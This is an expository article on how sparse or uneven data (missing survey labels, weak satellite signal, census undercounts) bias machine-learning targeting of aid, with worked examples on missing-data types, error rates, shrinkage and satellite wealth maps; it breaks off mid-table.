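# How uneven measurement skews what learned allocation systems treat as need

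## What allocation systems measure, and how data go missing

Governments and aid agencies that hand out cash, food or services have to decide who needs them most, usually without an up-to-date record of how most people live. Household surveys can provide this, but they are expensive. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a yearly Demographic and Health Survey (DHS, a long-running programme of household interviews in poorer countries) at 1.5 to 2 million dollars per country. Agencies have therefore begun to fill the gaps with learned allocation systems, which are models fitted to past data whose scores help decide who receives aid, services or money. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have used satellite-based poverty maps to guide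 social assistance.

The data behind such models cover people very unevenly. Measurement density, the amount of usable data per person or place, is often lowest where deprivation is worst. Sparse data can make a place look less needy than it is, make it look needier, or make little difference. The effect, and whether anyone can correct the error with existing data, depend a good deal on why the data are sparse.

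### From survey to payment

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 villages on its list and enough money to pay 200. It sends interviewers to 100 villages chosen at random. They visit twenty households in each village, ask what each household owns, and turn its answers into a score. The average of the twenty scores is the village's label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict.

Next the ministry gathers data that exist for all 1,000 villages, such as satellite images, and software converts each village's images to a row of numbers. An analyst fits a model to the 100 villages that also have a label. If y is a village's label and x is its row of numbers, this means finding a function f that makes the sum of (y − f(x))² over those 100 villages as small as possible. The analyst then computes f(x) for every village. The ministry sorts the villages by f(x), from poorest to richest, and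 pays them in that order until the budget runs out after the 200th. For the 900 villages that no interviewer visited, the decision depends entirely on x and on whatever relation between x and y held in the other 100.

Aiken and colleagues simulated much this procedure in ten countries. They trained a penalised linear regression on a random three quarters of each country's regions, used it to predict average wealth in the remaining quarter, and "paid" the poorest 20 per cent. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) used a neural network and data from roughly 70,000 surveyed neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their model accounts for about three quarters of the variation in wealth between neighbourhoods (an R² of 0.75), near the top of the range for this kind of work. They point out that this still doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a cut-off turns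 a small error into a large one. A village just below the poverty line gets nothing if the model places it just above.

### Proxies for need

The interviewers recorded possessions as a proxy for need, which no one recorded directly at any step. Wealth indices based on possessions are common because a visitor can check a roof or a toilet quickly. The International Wealth Index, which Pettersson and colleagues use, runs from 0 for a household that owns none of the listed assets to 100 for one that owns them all, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and three or more rooms. But assets change slowly, so a family whose harvest failed last month may have the same score as it did a year ago.

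Consumption, the value of what a household eats and uses over some period, is closer to what most people mean by poverty, but collecting it takes a longer interview. Aiken and colleagues had to use the measure available in each country: asset indices in eight of their ten countries, consumption in India, and income in the United States. They call all three "wealth", but models trained on different measures do not predict quite the same thing.

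Other systems infer need from records collected for other purposes. A city may send repair crews where residents complain, so its data include only the problems someone reported. A health insurer may identify the sickest patients by their past medical spending, but spending reflects only the care people received, so someone who is ill and never sees a doctor has no spending on record.

The choice of proxy can greatly change how many households are counted as in need. *AllotNet* (2026), which tests a model for ranking households for humanitarian aid, applies two common food-security standards to the same 2016 survey file from Kismayo, Somalia. It counts 373 households as in need under a graded classification of food insecurity and 641 under a cut-off on a food consumption score.

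A proxy also has to be predictable from the available data, and some are harder to predict than others. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports how well models predict consumption in nine African countries. Ordinary linear regression accounts for 50 per cent of the variation in Burkina Faso but only 12 per cent in Ethiopia. XGBoost, a far more flexible method that combines many decision trees, does slightly better in four of the countries and slightly worse in five. The limit seems to be how much the inputs reveal about consumption, so a more sophisticated model would probably not help much.

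### Three kinds of thin measurement

The ministry's procedure requires labels to train on, inputs to predict from, and an initial list of villages and their inhabitants. Any of these can be incomplete, and people often call all three problems "missing data", although they require different remedies.

Labels are scarce when interviewers reach too few people, or none, in some part of the country. The planners of Somalia's 2020 Health and Demographic Survey, for example, divided the country into 55 strata by region and by urban, rural or nomadic life, then dropped eight because of insecurity. According to *Level of completion of maternity continuum of care among ever-married women*, this removed all of Lower Shabelle and Middle Juba, and the rural and nomadic parts of Bay. Satellites photograph Middle Juba as well as anywhere else, so an analyst could still produce a score for every village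 there, but no labels from the region would support those scores.

Weak input signal is a different problem, in which labels may be plentiful but the inputs barely differ between people whose circumstances differ a great deal. Satellite measurements of light at night are widely used as a sign of economic activity, but Tan and colleagues note that this light is often faint or absent in the poorest areas. Two dark villages have the same x, so the model must give them the same score, even if one is poor and the other destitute. More interviews would give a more precise estimate of the average wealth of dark villages but would not help distinguish these two. The analyst needs another input for that, such as daytime images, which did better than night lights in a comparison across five African countries.

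Population counts also leave people out. If a census counts 400 people in a village of 600, the village may get an accurate poverty score and still receive money for only 400. *Disappearing people* (Espey, Tatem and Thomson, 2025) cites an estimate from the UN Economic Commission for Africa that about one African in three went uncounted in the 2020 round of censuses. The figure includes both people whom census-takers missed and people in countries that held no census. South Africa held a census in 2022, and a follow-up survey suggests that it missed up to 31 per cent of the population.

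One of these problems can make another worse. Survey planners usually draw their samples from a list of households, so a person missing from the list can never supply a label. Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, estimates that 250 million people worldwide are missing from such lists. The lists omit homeless people, people in institutions and nomads by design, and tend to under-represent slum residents in practice. *Who counts in poverty research?* observes that income surveys in rich countries also typically cover only private households. Researchers then routinely generalise from these surveys to the whole population.

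### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is recorded. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) introduced this scheme and examines when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made the data go missing.

A 2022 survey measured measles immunity in two districts of Zambia, urban Ndola and rural Choma. Field workers spent two days in each selected neighbourhood listing households door to door, then drew their sample from that list. Kostandova, Mutembo and colleagues (2024) report in *Who is missed in a community-based survey* that 2,738 households, or 23 per cent, had no chance of selection, mostly because nobody was home during listing or because the family expected to be away during the interviews.

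Suppose the team had aimed to record household wealth, and ignore that it interviewed only a sample of the listed households. Let Y be a household's wealth, let X be what is known about every household, interviewed or not (here, just its district), and let R = 1 if the household's wealth was recorded. The percentages in the next three paragraphs are invented.

Wealth is missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of being recorded is the same for everybody:

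P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

Every household would have had the same 77 per cent chance, whether rich or poor, in Ndola or Choma, as if the team had listed everyone and then lost some of the forms at random.

It is missing at random (MAR) if the chance depends only on things that are observed:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

A survey team might reach 70 per cent of households in Ndola and 85 per cent in Choma, with wealth making no difference to which households it reached within each district. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", a misleading name because the gaps are not random in the everyday sense. Within a district, the recorded households resemble the unrecorded ones and can therefore stand in for them.

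Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that a household's value is recorded, P(R = 1 | X, Y), depends on the value itself, Y, even among households with the same observed characteristics, X. Suppose a survey team in Ndola finds 80 per cent of better-off households at home but only 60 per cent of poor ones, whose members are out working. The recorded households are then richer on average than the unrecorded ones, and adjusting for district does not correct the bias because it arises within the district.

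Rubin's own wording was a little narrower. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) quotes his condition that the probability of the observed pattern of gaps be "the same for all possible values of the missing data". Most later authors, and the formula above, require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, not only the one that did. Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR.

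An analyst can find evidence against MCAR in the data, for instance by checking whether the team reached fewer households in one district than in the other. Telling MAR from MNAR would require comparing the wealth of recorded and unrecorded households within a district, but nobody has wealth data for the unrecorded ones. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, conclude that the data alone can never definitively settle the question. This is a problem because modern methods for handling missing data generally start by assuming MAR, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* points out.

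About three months after the survey began, Kostandova and colleagues returned to a sample of the missed households and enrolled 672 people. The missed households were 20 per cent smaller than the others, 25 per cent less likely to include children, and less wealthy, so wealth was not missing completely at random. Whether data are missing at random depends on which variables X contains. Wealth might still have been missing at random if missed and surveyed households of the same size in the same neighbourhood did not differ in wealth, and if the analyst knows the size of the missed households.

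Missing some households did little practical damage in this instance. When the researchers simulated a survey that included them, their estimates of care-seeking, measles vaccination and measles immunity among young children changed by less than 5 per cent. They had to predict immunity for the missed children because they took no blood on the second visit. The simulation did not cover average wealth, so it provides little evidence about how that estimate would change.

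MAR is not always enough. In Middle Juba, the chance of an interview was zero for rich and poor households alike, which satisfies MAR if X includes the region. But because no households were recorded there, an analyst can only assume that the relation between images and wealth found elsewhere in Somalia also holds in Middle Juba.

### Exclusion and inclusion error

Two numbers describe how well a programme picks its recipients. Exclusion error is the share of those in need whom it leaves out. Inclusion error is the share of those it selects who are not in need. Suppose four villages out of ten are in need, and a model ranks all ten imperfectly:

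| Villages paid | Of these, in need | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 = 50% | 0 of 2 = 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 4 = 25% | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 of 4 = 0% | 4 of 8 = 50% |

The two errors are equal in the middle row because there are four places and four villages in need, so each needy village left out frees a place for a village that is not in need. More generally, if N villages are in need, the programme pays K, and C of those it pays are in need, exclusion error is 1 − C/N and inclusion error is 1 − C/K. These are equal when K equals N. Aiken and colleagues need to report only one figure because they select the fifth predicted to be poorest and compare it with the fifth that is actually poorest.

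When the number of places (K) differs from the number of households in need (N), the errors reflect the budget as much as the model. *AllotNet* reports exclusion and inclusion errors for a programme that selects 15 per cent of households. In the Kismayo file, this gives about 173 places for the 373 households in need by the graded classification. Exclusion error is 62 per cent and inclusion error is 19 per cent, but even a perfect ranking would have excluded 54 per cent of households in need. The GIFMM 2020 file has about 465 places for 160 households in need, and exclusion error falls to 10 per cent while inclusion error rises to 69 per cent. *AllotNet* singles this out as a case where the score targets poverty well, but much of the low exclusion error is due to having more places than households in need. When the two numbers are equal, both errors are 50 per cent in GIFMM 2020, compared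 with 35 per cent in Kismayo.

Error rates can also differ in their denominators. When Pettersson and colleagues sort neighbourhoods by predicted wealth alone, with the poverty line at 20 on the index, they misplace 20 per cent of those below the line and 13 per cent of those above it. The first figure is an exclusion error, but the second is not an inclusion error in the sense used here, because it is a share of all neighbourhoods above the line.

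Both errors are measured only among people on the list. A programme that reaches nine in ten of the poor households on its list will report an exclusion error of 10 per cent. If a quarter of all poor households are missing from the list, the true figure is 32.5 per cent.

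## How sparse measurement turns into low estimated need

A place with few measurements can receive a low estimate of need for two reasons. Nobody may have recorded the need there, or a model with little information about the place may have predicted something close to the average. More data of the same kind usually make the model's prediction more precise, but they still won't include the unrecorded need.

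### Unrecorded need counted as no need

A hypothetical aid office serves two districts, East and West, with 300 needy households each. The office learns of a household only when somebody reports it. The reporting rate is 60 per cent in East and 20 per cent in West, so the office has 180 households on record in East and 60 in West. It has money for 240 households and pays everyone on record. If it had known the true numbers, it would have paid 120 households in each district.

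| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Needy households | 300 | 300 |
| Reporting rate | 60% | 20% |
| On record and paid | 180 | 60 |
| Exclusion error | 40% | 80% |
| Exclusion error if each district had 120 places | 60% | 60% |

Exclusion error across the two districts combined is 60 per cent under either split, so publishing only the overall figure hides the problem.

A model trained on these records reproduces the gap. Let Y = 1 if a household is needy, S = 1 if it is on record, and X stand for its observed characteristics, including its district. If households that are not in need never get onto the record, then

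P(S = 1 | X) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) × P(Y = 1 | X)

The share of households on record equals the reporting rate times the share in need. Suppose 30 per cent of households are in need in both East and West, but the reporting rate is 60 per cent in East and 20 per cent in West. A model that predicts who is on record will learn rates of 18 per cent for East and 6 per cent for West. Ten times as many records, gathered at the same reporting rates, would only bring its estimates closer to those figures.

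Machine-learning researchers call such data positive-unlabelled. The households on record are known positives, and the rest are a mixture of households that are not needy and needy ones that nobody reported. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but rarely the ones a patient does not have. Analysts often treat everyone without a label as a negative because standard methods then work unmodified. In the previous section's terms, the data are missing not at random, since a household's need can appear on record only if it exists.

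The office can still split its money correctly when the reporting rate is low, as long as the rate is the same in both districts. At 40 per cent, it would have 120 households on record in each, though it would put total need at 240 households instead of 600. Bekker and Davis show that the ranking of places also stays correct if the reporting rate rises with the probability of being needy, as it might when the most desperate cases are the most visible. The records would then exaggerate the differences between places.

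The ranking can be wrong when reporting varies for other reasons, such as distance from an office or distrust of officials. If the reporting rates were 60 per cent in East and 20 per cent in West, West would have more households on record only if it had more than 900 in need, over three times as many as East. Uneven reporting also seems to be normal. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) states that selection biases affect most positive-unlabelled data. Where officials look for need mainly among the people they already serve, this year's allocation can also affect next year's records.

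### Why records alone cannot separate need from reporting

The office has 60 households on record in West. That number is equally consistent with 300 needy households of which 20 per cent reported, 100 of which 60 per cent reported, and 60 that all reported.

It might seem that several years of records would settle the matter. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, show why they would not. Suppose the true number of cases in a year, y, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the usual model for counts of independent events. Each case reaches the record with probability π. The probability of recording exactly z cases is then a sum over every true number that could have produced them:

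P(z) = Σ [e^(−λ) λ^y / y!] × [y! / (z! (y − z)!)] π^z (1 − π)^(y − z), for y = z, z + 1, z + 2, …

The y! cancels, and the terms without y come out of the sum:

P(z) = e^(−λ) (πλ)^z / z! × Σ [(1 − π)λ]^(y − z) / (y − z)!

The remaining sum is the series for e^((1 − π)λ), which leaves

P(z) = e^(−πλ) (πλ)^z / z!

This is again a Poisson distribution, with mean πλ. The reporting rate and the true rate appear only as a product, so with a century of records from West we could establish that the product is 60 but could not identify either factor.

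Adding explanatory variables does not automatically help. Stoner and colleagues found that the model alone cannot determine whether a variable affects the number of cases or their reporting. If poorer areas have fewer records, lower need and less reporting fit the data equally well, and the analyst has to decide whether to model poverty as affecting need or reporting.

The missing information therefore has to come from outside the records. Stoner and colleagues studied tuberculosis in 557 small regions of Brazil, where the law requires notification of every case. Inventory studies still estimated that only 91, 84 and 87 per cent of cases were detected nationally in 2012, 2013 and 2014. The researchers gave their model a plausible range for the average reporting rate and let the rate vary between regions with the share of patients who started treatment within a day, which they took as a sign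 of how well a region funds its surveillance. The estimated national level therefore depends on that range, while the estimated regional differences rest on the assumption that prompt treatment is related to reporting and not to how much tuberculosis there is.

Other assumptions can also make it possible to estimate the reporting rate. If every household in a group is known to be in need, such as the residents of an emergency camp, the reporting rate is the share of those households on record. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses the fact that neighbouring areas tend to flood together.

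An office that only has to divide a fixed budget needs to know the ratio of need between districts, not the totals. Suppose households with the same characteristics are equally likely to be needy in East and West. If 18 per cent of one kind of household are on record in East and 6 per cent in West, the threefold gap must come from reporting, and the office can divide it out. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) develops a method for estimating such ratios from under-reported health data. However, the office cannot confirm the assumption of equal need from the records. If West is poorer in ways that the observed characteristics miss, the correction will understate its need.

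Knowing the reporting rate is not enough to fully correct the records. Dividing 60 by 0.2 gives 300, which is right on average. But if each of the 300 households reports independently, the number on record in West will vary from year to year with a standard deviation of about 7, which becomes 35 after dividing by 0.2. The same calculation for East gives a standard deviation of 14. Division also doesn't correct patterns over time. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) simulated an epidemic and found that under-reporting weakens the estimated link between each count and the one before. Multiplying every count by the same number cannot restore that link, because it does not change the correlation between successive counts.

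### How thin information pulls predictions towards the average

Prediction models have a standard way of dealing with noisy figures, which is to discount them. Let w be a village's true wealth, with mean μ and variance V across all villages. The analyst does not see w but a noisy reading x = w + u, where the error u averages zero, has variance N and is unrelated to w. The analyst wants the straight line a + bx that predicts w with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of x and w divided by the variance of x:

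b = V / (V + N)

Call this number r. It lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise grows. The best line passes through the point where both x and w equal μ, so a = (1 − r)μ, and the prediction is rx + (1 − r)μ. For villages with the same true wealth the errors in x average out, which gives

expected prediction = r × true wealth + (1 − r) × mean

Khani and Liang (2019) go through this derivation in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* and stress that it holds even with unlimited training data. Discounting is sensible because villages near the average are more common than extreme ones, so a reading of 20 more often comes from a village at 25 with an error of −5 than from a village at 15 with an error of +5.

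Suppose mean wealth is 50, villages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 15, and so do households within a village. Nine interviews in a village give an average with an error variance of 225/9 = 25, so r = 225/250 = 0.9. One interview gives an error variance of 225, so r = 0.5. The expected predictions are:

| True wealth | Nine interviews (r = 0.9) | One interview (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
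| 20 | 23 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 77 | 65 |

If a programme pays every village with a predicted wealth below 30, the average prediction for a village with a true wealth of 20 is low enough to qualify after nine interviews but not after one. Individual predictions vary around these averages. If wealth and errors are normally distributed, the village has a 94 per cent chance of being paid with nine interviews and a 25 per cent chance with one.

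A weak input signal has the same effect, because r is also the squared correlation between the reading and the true value. If satellite images account for half of the variation in wealth, r is 0.5 no matter how many villages the analyst has labels for.

Scarce labels can cause shrinkage in another way. Many models include a penalty that discourages large adjustments unless plenty of data support them. Suppose the images make one region look 30 points richer than it is, and the analyst lets the model add a correction c for that region. If e is the difference between a village's label and its image-based prediction, the model chooses c to minimise Σ(e − c)² + kc², where k sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

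c = n / (n + k) × (average of e)

where n is the number of labelled villages in the region. With k = 10, a region with 90 labels gets a correction of −27, a region with 10 labels gets −15, and a region with none gets no correction and keeps the whole 30-point error.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe the same tendency in satellite models. If a model is trained on thousands of examples with wealth scores around 70 but only one with a score of 80, it will shift its prediction for a village at 80 down towards 70. Real wealth maps show this kind of shrinkage.

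### Who loses, and when the ranking changes

Where coverage is thin, shrinkage lowers estimated need in places that are poorer than average and raises it in places that are richer. For example, the rich, thinly measured village at 80 in the table comes out at 65, so a programme that excluded only villages above 70 would pay it by mistake. Underestimates of need get most of the attention because coverage is often thinnest in poor places.

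If r is the same everywhere, shrinkage leaves the expected order of villages unchanged, because it multiplies every true difference between them by the same positive number. A programme that pays the poorest fifth would therefore choose the same villages as before, but one with a fixed cut-off would not. With r = 0.5 everywhere and a cut-off of 30, a village's expected prediction falls below the cut-off only if its true wealth is below 10.

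Unequal shrinkage can reverse the order in which villages are ranked. A village at 20 with one interview has an expected prediction of 35, while a village at 30 with nine interviews has an expected prediction of 32, so the poorer village looks richer. In general, a village with r = 0.5 ranks as poorer than one with r = 0.9 only if it is at least 1.8 times as far below the mean.

An analyst could avoid this by ranking villages on their raw survey averages, without shrinkage. Each average is then unbiased, but the noisy ones vary widely and so crowd both ends of the list. Small schools similarly fill the top and bottom of league tables because their averages depend on few pupils. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (1999) bases the claim in its title on maps of counties with unequal sample sizes.

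In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) modeled selection from two groups with the same normal distribution of true quality, where the estimates of quality were unbiased but noisier for one group. Ranking candidates by the raw estimates selects too many people from the group with noisier estimates when there are places for fewer than half the candidates, and too few when there are places for more than half.

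Applied to the villages above, the choice between raw and shrunken estimates decides which group gets more places. Suppose half the villages have one interview and half have nine, true wealth has the same normal distribution in both halves, and a ministry pays the fifth of villages that look poorest. Counting the truly poorest fifth as in need gives these results:

| Ranking by | Interviews per village | Share of villages paid | Exclusion error |
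|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 1 | 23% | 37% |
| Raw averages | 9 | 17% | 27% |
| Shrunken estimates | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| Shrunken estimates | 9 | 23% | 11% |

Overall exclusion error is about 32 per cent with raw averages and 31 per cent with shrunken estimates. Shrinkage reduces the error slightly by moving places to villages where the ministry can be surer of finding poverty, but this excludes more poor people in thinly measured villages.

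A learned model can behave like the upper or the lower half of the table, depending on how it treats unreliable data. A linear regression with a single slope shrinks all readings by the same factor, so it ranks villages in the same order as the raw readings. Flexible models can learn to discount uninformative images more heavily. Small-area estimation, a family of methods that combine sparse local surveys with other data, is designed to discount less reliable data in this way.

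A quota is one possible remedy. In Emelianov and colleagues' model, requiring equal selection rates from both groups always improves the average quality of those selected, compared with ranking by raw estimates. They add that this may not hold if the decision-maker already allows for the difference in noise. In the table, imposing a quota on the ranking by shrunken estimates would give sparsely measured villages more places but somewhat reduce overall accuracy.

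### Shrinking towards a group's own average

So far every prediction has moved towards the mean of all villages. This produces unequal errors when groups differ in average wealth, even if their data are equally good. Khani and Liang give an example with the same amount of noise for everyone. A larger group has a mean of 1 and a group half its size has a mean of 4, so the overall mean is 2. The best single line has a slope of 8/11. On average it overestimates the larger group by 0.27 and underestimates the smaller one by 0.55, because the smaller group is further from the overall mean. If the smaller group were the poorer one, the line would overestimate its wealth instead.

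Adding group membership to the model's inputs makes it shrink each prediction towards the mean of that person's group. This removes the average error in each group, but people with the same true value now get different predictions if they are in different groups. In the example, someone whose true value is 2.5 gets a prediction of 1.6 as a member of the larger group and 3.4 as a member of the smaller one.

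For a village with a true wealth of 20 and r = 0.5, shrinking towards a regional mean of 25 gives a prediction of 22.5, below the cut-off of 30. If the same village is in a region with a mean of 60, its prediction is 40, which is worse than the 35 it got from the pooled mean. Using regional means therefore helps poor villages in poor regions but hurts those in rich ones. Regional means also go out of date. Khani and Liang found that when the groups later become alike, the pooled model's unequal errors disappear at once, but those of the model with group information persist for some time. Predictions for a region that has recently become poor would still be pulled towards its old average.

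Economists studied a similar problem in hiring decades earlier. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reviews models by Phelps (1972) and by Aigner and Cain (1977) in which employers judge workers from noisy signals. If two groups have the same true distribution and the employer makes the best use of each signal, the average estimate is the same for both groups, even if the signal is poorer for one. A poorer signal only narrows the spread of the estimates. So thin information alone cannot lower a whole group's average estimated need. The loss falls on the group's poorest members, the people an aid programme is trying to find, because their estimates move towards the middle.

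The same literature offers some support for better measurement over quotas. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) compares the two for a lender choosing among applicants. Favouring the group with the lower average modestly raised the share of its good applicants who got loans, but reduced that share in the other group. Gathering better information about the lower-average group also raised the share of its good applicants who got loans, and left the other group's share roughly unchanged. But gathering information costs money in both lending and aid, while a quota needs no new interviews.

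### Experiments that vary a group's share of the training data

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) tested how much under-representation matters in five datasets by varying one group's share of a fixed-size training set from none to all and measuring the error for each group. In the skin-lesion photographs, overall error rose sharply once patients aged 55 and over made up less than a fifth of the training set. In the book reviews, online-course records and census income data, overall error was much less sensitive to the mix, though errors for the separate groups could still change a good deal.

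They summarised the results with a formula for a group's error:

error ≈ A × n_g^(−p) + B × n^(−q) + D

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number, and D is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If A is large, the group needs examples of its own, whereas if B is large, data from any group will help. B was close to zero for a set of animal and vehicle photographs, but both terms mattered for book reviews. The fitted values were unstable, and the paper warns against reading much into any one of them.

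If A is the same for all groups and p = 1, the formula implies that survey planners can minimise overall error by sampling groups in proportion to the square root of their population share. A group that makes up 10 per cent of the population would then supply 25 per cent of the training data.

Giving extra weight to a group's few examples helped most when the group was very scarce, but starting with a better-balanced dataset helped more. For the book reviews, weighting made predictions worse. Adding group membership to the inputs could also hurt groups with very few examples, probably because the model had too little data to estimate anything specific to them. This limits the use of group means, since a region with hardly any interviews has no reliable mean to shrink estimates towards.

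In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied why some groups need their own data and others do not. Using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, they varied groups' shares of the training data in eleven steps from 0 to 100 per cent. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether it had trained only on old patients or on none. A skin image model lost almost 10 per cent of its accuracy on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source. Common explanations, such as a group's scarcity in earlier training data or the model's initial poor performance on it, did not consistently predict which groups needed their own data.

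A better predictor was how far apart the model placed the groups in its internal representation, the row of numbers into which it converts each image. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model that had learned to tell odd digits from even ones performed well on digits in a colour missing from its later training, because colour is irrelevant to the task. It did much worse on digits above five if that training had left them out. Alloula and colleagues also proved that if the distributions of the two groups' representations differ by at most ε among cases with the same correct answer, then changing the mix of groups changes either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

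By this reasoning, missing rural labels would do a lot of harm if poverty looked different in the model's input data for villages and towns, and little harm otherwise. This is an extrapolation because neither set of experiments involved poverty maps. Both measured the size of errors but not their direction, so they cannot show whether an underrepresented group would look richer or poorer than it is.

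In *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys*, Sibilla, Voukelatou and colleagues (2026) took eight household surveys from six countries and kept only a small sample of each, typically one cluster of about ten households per region. A generative model learned from this sample how household conditions vary with a place's travel time to market, estimated wealth and climate. The model then generated artificial households for the places left out, and the researchers compared them with the real households there.

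In one test, the model was trained only on urban households. Its error across all outcomes did not change significantly (p = 0.149), but its error on wealth, spending, education and living space was significantly larger than with a balanced sample (p = 0.030). On these outcomes, the model had a clear advantage over simply resampling the survey when the sample was balanced, but no significant advantage when it was urban only (p = 0.072). The evidence is fairly weak, because several outcomes come from the same households and the significance tests treat them as independent. But the pattern is plausible, since wealth and schooling differ more between town and country than many other outcomes do, and the model had no rural households to learn the difference from.

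The same study tested whether better local estimates led to a better ranking of regions, using samples that included rural households. In three surveys, from Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Yemen, the model's rank correlation with the full survey was 0.05 to 0.25 higher than resampling's. In four others the two methods were indistinguishable, and in a second Nigerian survey the model did worse. Sibilla and colleagues explain that when the error in each region's estimate is about as large as the differences between regions, reducing the error somewhat may not put the regions in the right order.

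## Satellite wealth maps in ten countries

Aiken and colleagues measured how much satellite images reveal about wealth in ten countries, and how a weak signal in the images would change who gets aid.

### How a wealth map is made

An analyst first has to match survey answers to images. The DHS groups its interviews into clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and publishes one map point per cluster. To protect respondents' privacy, it moves each point at random by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside. The analyst therefore has to use an image of a wider area that should contain the cluster. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, used squares 6.72 kilometres across, much of which may be unrelated to the cluster. Their predictions got worse when they deliberately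 shifted the points further, so the original displacement probably reduces accuracy somewhat too.

Aiken and colleagues then turned the images into numbers using MOSAIKS, a public dataset that divides satellite photographs from 2019 into tiles about a kilometre wide. Software slides a small random pattern across a tile and records, as a single number, how strongly the tile matches it on average. Repeating this with other patterns gives 4,000 numbers per tile. The patterns are arbitrary and stay fixed, so at this stage the software learns nothing about roofs, roads or wealth. Each DHS cluster overlaps between 16 and 88 tiles, and its row of numbers, x, is the average over those tiles.

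The last step is the penalised regression, here of a type called ridge regression. If y is a region's surveyed wealth, it chooses coefficients β to minimise

Σ(y − β·x)² + λ Σβ²

The second sum keeps the 4,000 coefficients small. Without it, the regression could fit the training regions perfectly and predict badly everywhere else, because there were few training regions (only 846 in Honduras, for example). Aiken and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, by testing different values on held-back parts of the training data. Computing β·x for every place in the country gives the map.

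### Maps since 2016 and the programmes that used them

Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, drew wide attention to the idea by explaining up to 75 per cent of the variation in local wealth or spending in five African countries. They had far too few survey labels to teach a neural network to interpret satellite images. Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, describe a way round this shortage. They first trained a network to predict night-time light from daytime images, because light readings exist for the whole planet. This taught the network to pick out roads, buildings and farmland, and they reused those features to predict poverty.

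Yeh and colleagues trained a model directly on the surveyed wealth of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. It explained about 70 per cent of the variation between villages in countries it had not trained on. Chi and colleagues later used satellite, phone-network and Facebook connectivity data to build the Relative Wealth Index, which covers 135 low- and middle-income countries in tiles of 2.4 kilometres. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data* explains that the index's scores can only be used to compare places within the same country. Accuracy also varies a lot between countries. In *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, models that combined many free data sources explained only 14 per cent of the variation in wealth in the worst case.

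The most recent maps need fewer labels and follow changes over time better. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained a large network on three million pairs of images, each showing the same place in two seasons, to teach it to ignore seasonal change. They then adjusted it with survey data from 34 African countries and mapped the continent's wealth in 2015 and 2025. The Africa-wide R² is 0.63, no higher than the figures from 2016 and 2020, though differences in countries and tests make the comparison rough. But when trained on full censuses, the model explained 69 per cent of the variation in ten-year wealth changes in Malawi and 46 per cent in Mozambique. Yeh and colleagues' models had explained 15 to 17 per cent for changes between surveys, which are a much noisier target.

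Nigeria's government, like programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, used a satellite-based map to target aid, in its case to guide an expansion of cash transfers to the urban poor in January 2021. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) describes the analysis behind that decision. The latest DHS had interviewed households in only 13.8 per cent of Nigeria's wards, its smallest administrative units, so a programme relying on the survey alone would have had to guess the rest. In a simulation, transfers went to the wards estimated to be poorest until they had reached 10 per cent of the country's poor. With the satellite map, 92 per cent of transfers went to poor people, compared with 79 per cent with the survey and guesses. For the extreme poor, the figures were 41 and 31 per cent.

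Malawi's programme, an emergency cash scheme during the COVID-19 pandemic, was also urban. In both countries, officials needed to tell poor parts of cities from richer ones, which is harder to do with satellite maps than telling cities from villages.

### Accuracy within towns and within the countryside

Aiken and colleagues repeated their random split of each country's regions 100 times and averaged the results. A region was a DHS cluster in seven of the countries, a municipality in Mexico, a census area in the United States, and a town or group of villages in India. They measured accuracy mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put regions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also ran their simulated programme for the poorest fifth of regions, first across the whole country and then separately among its urban and rural regions.

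| Regions compared | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | Share of paid regions that belong to the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
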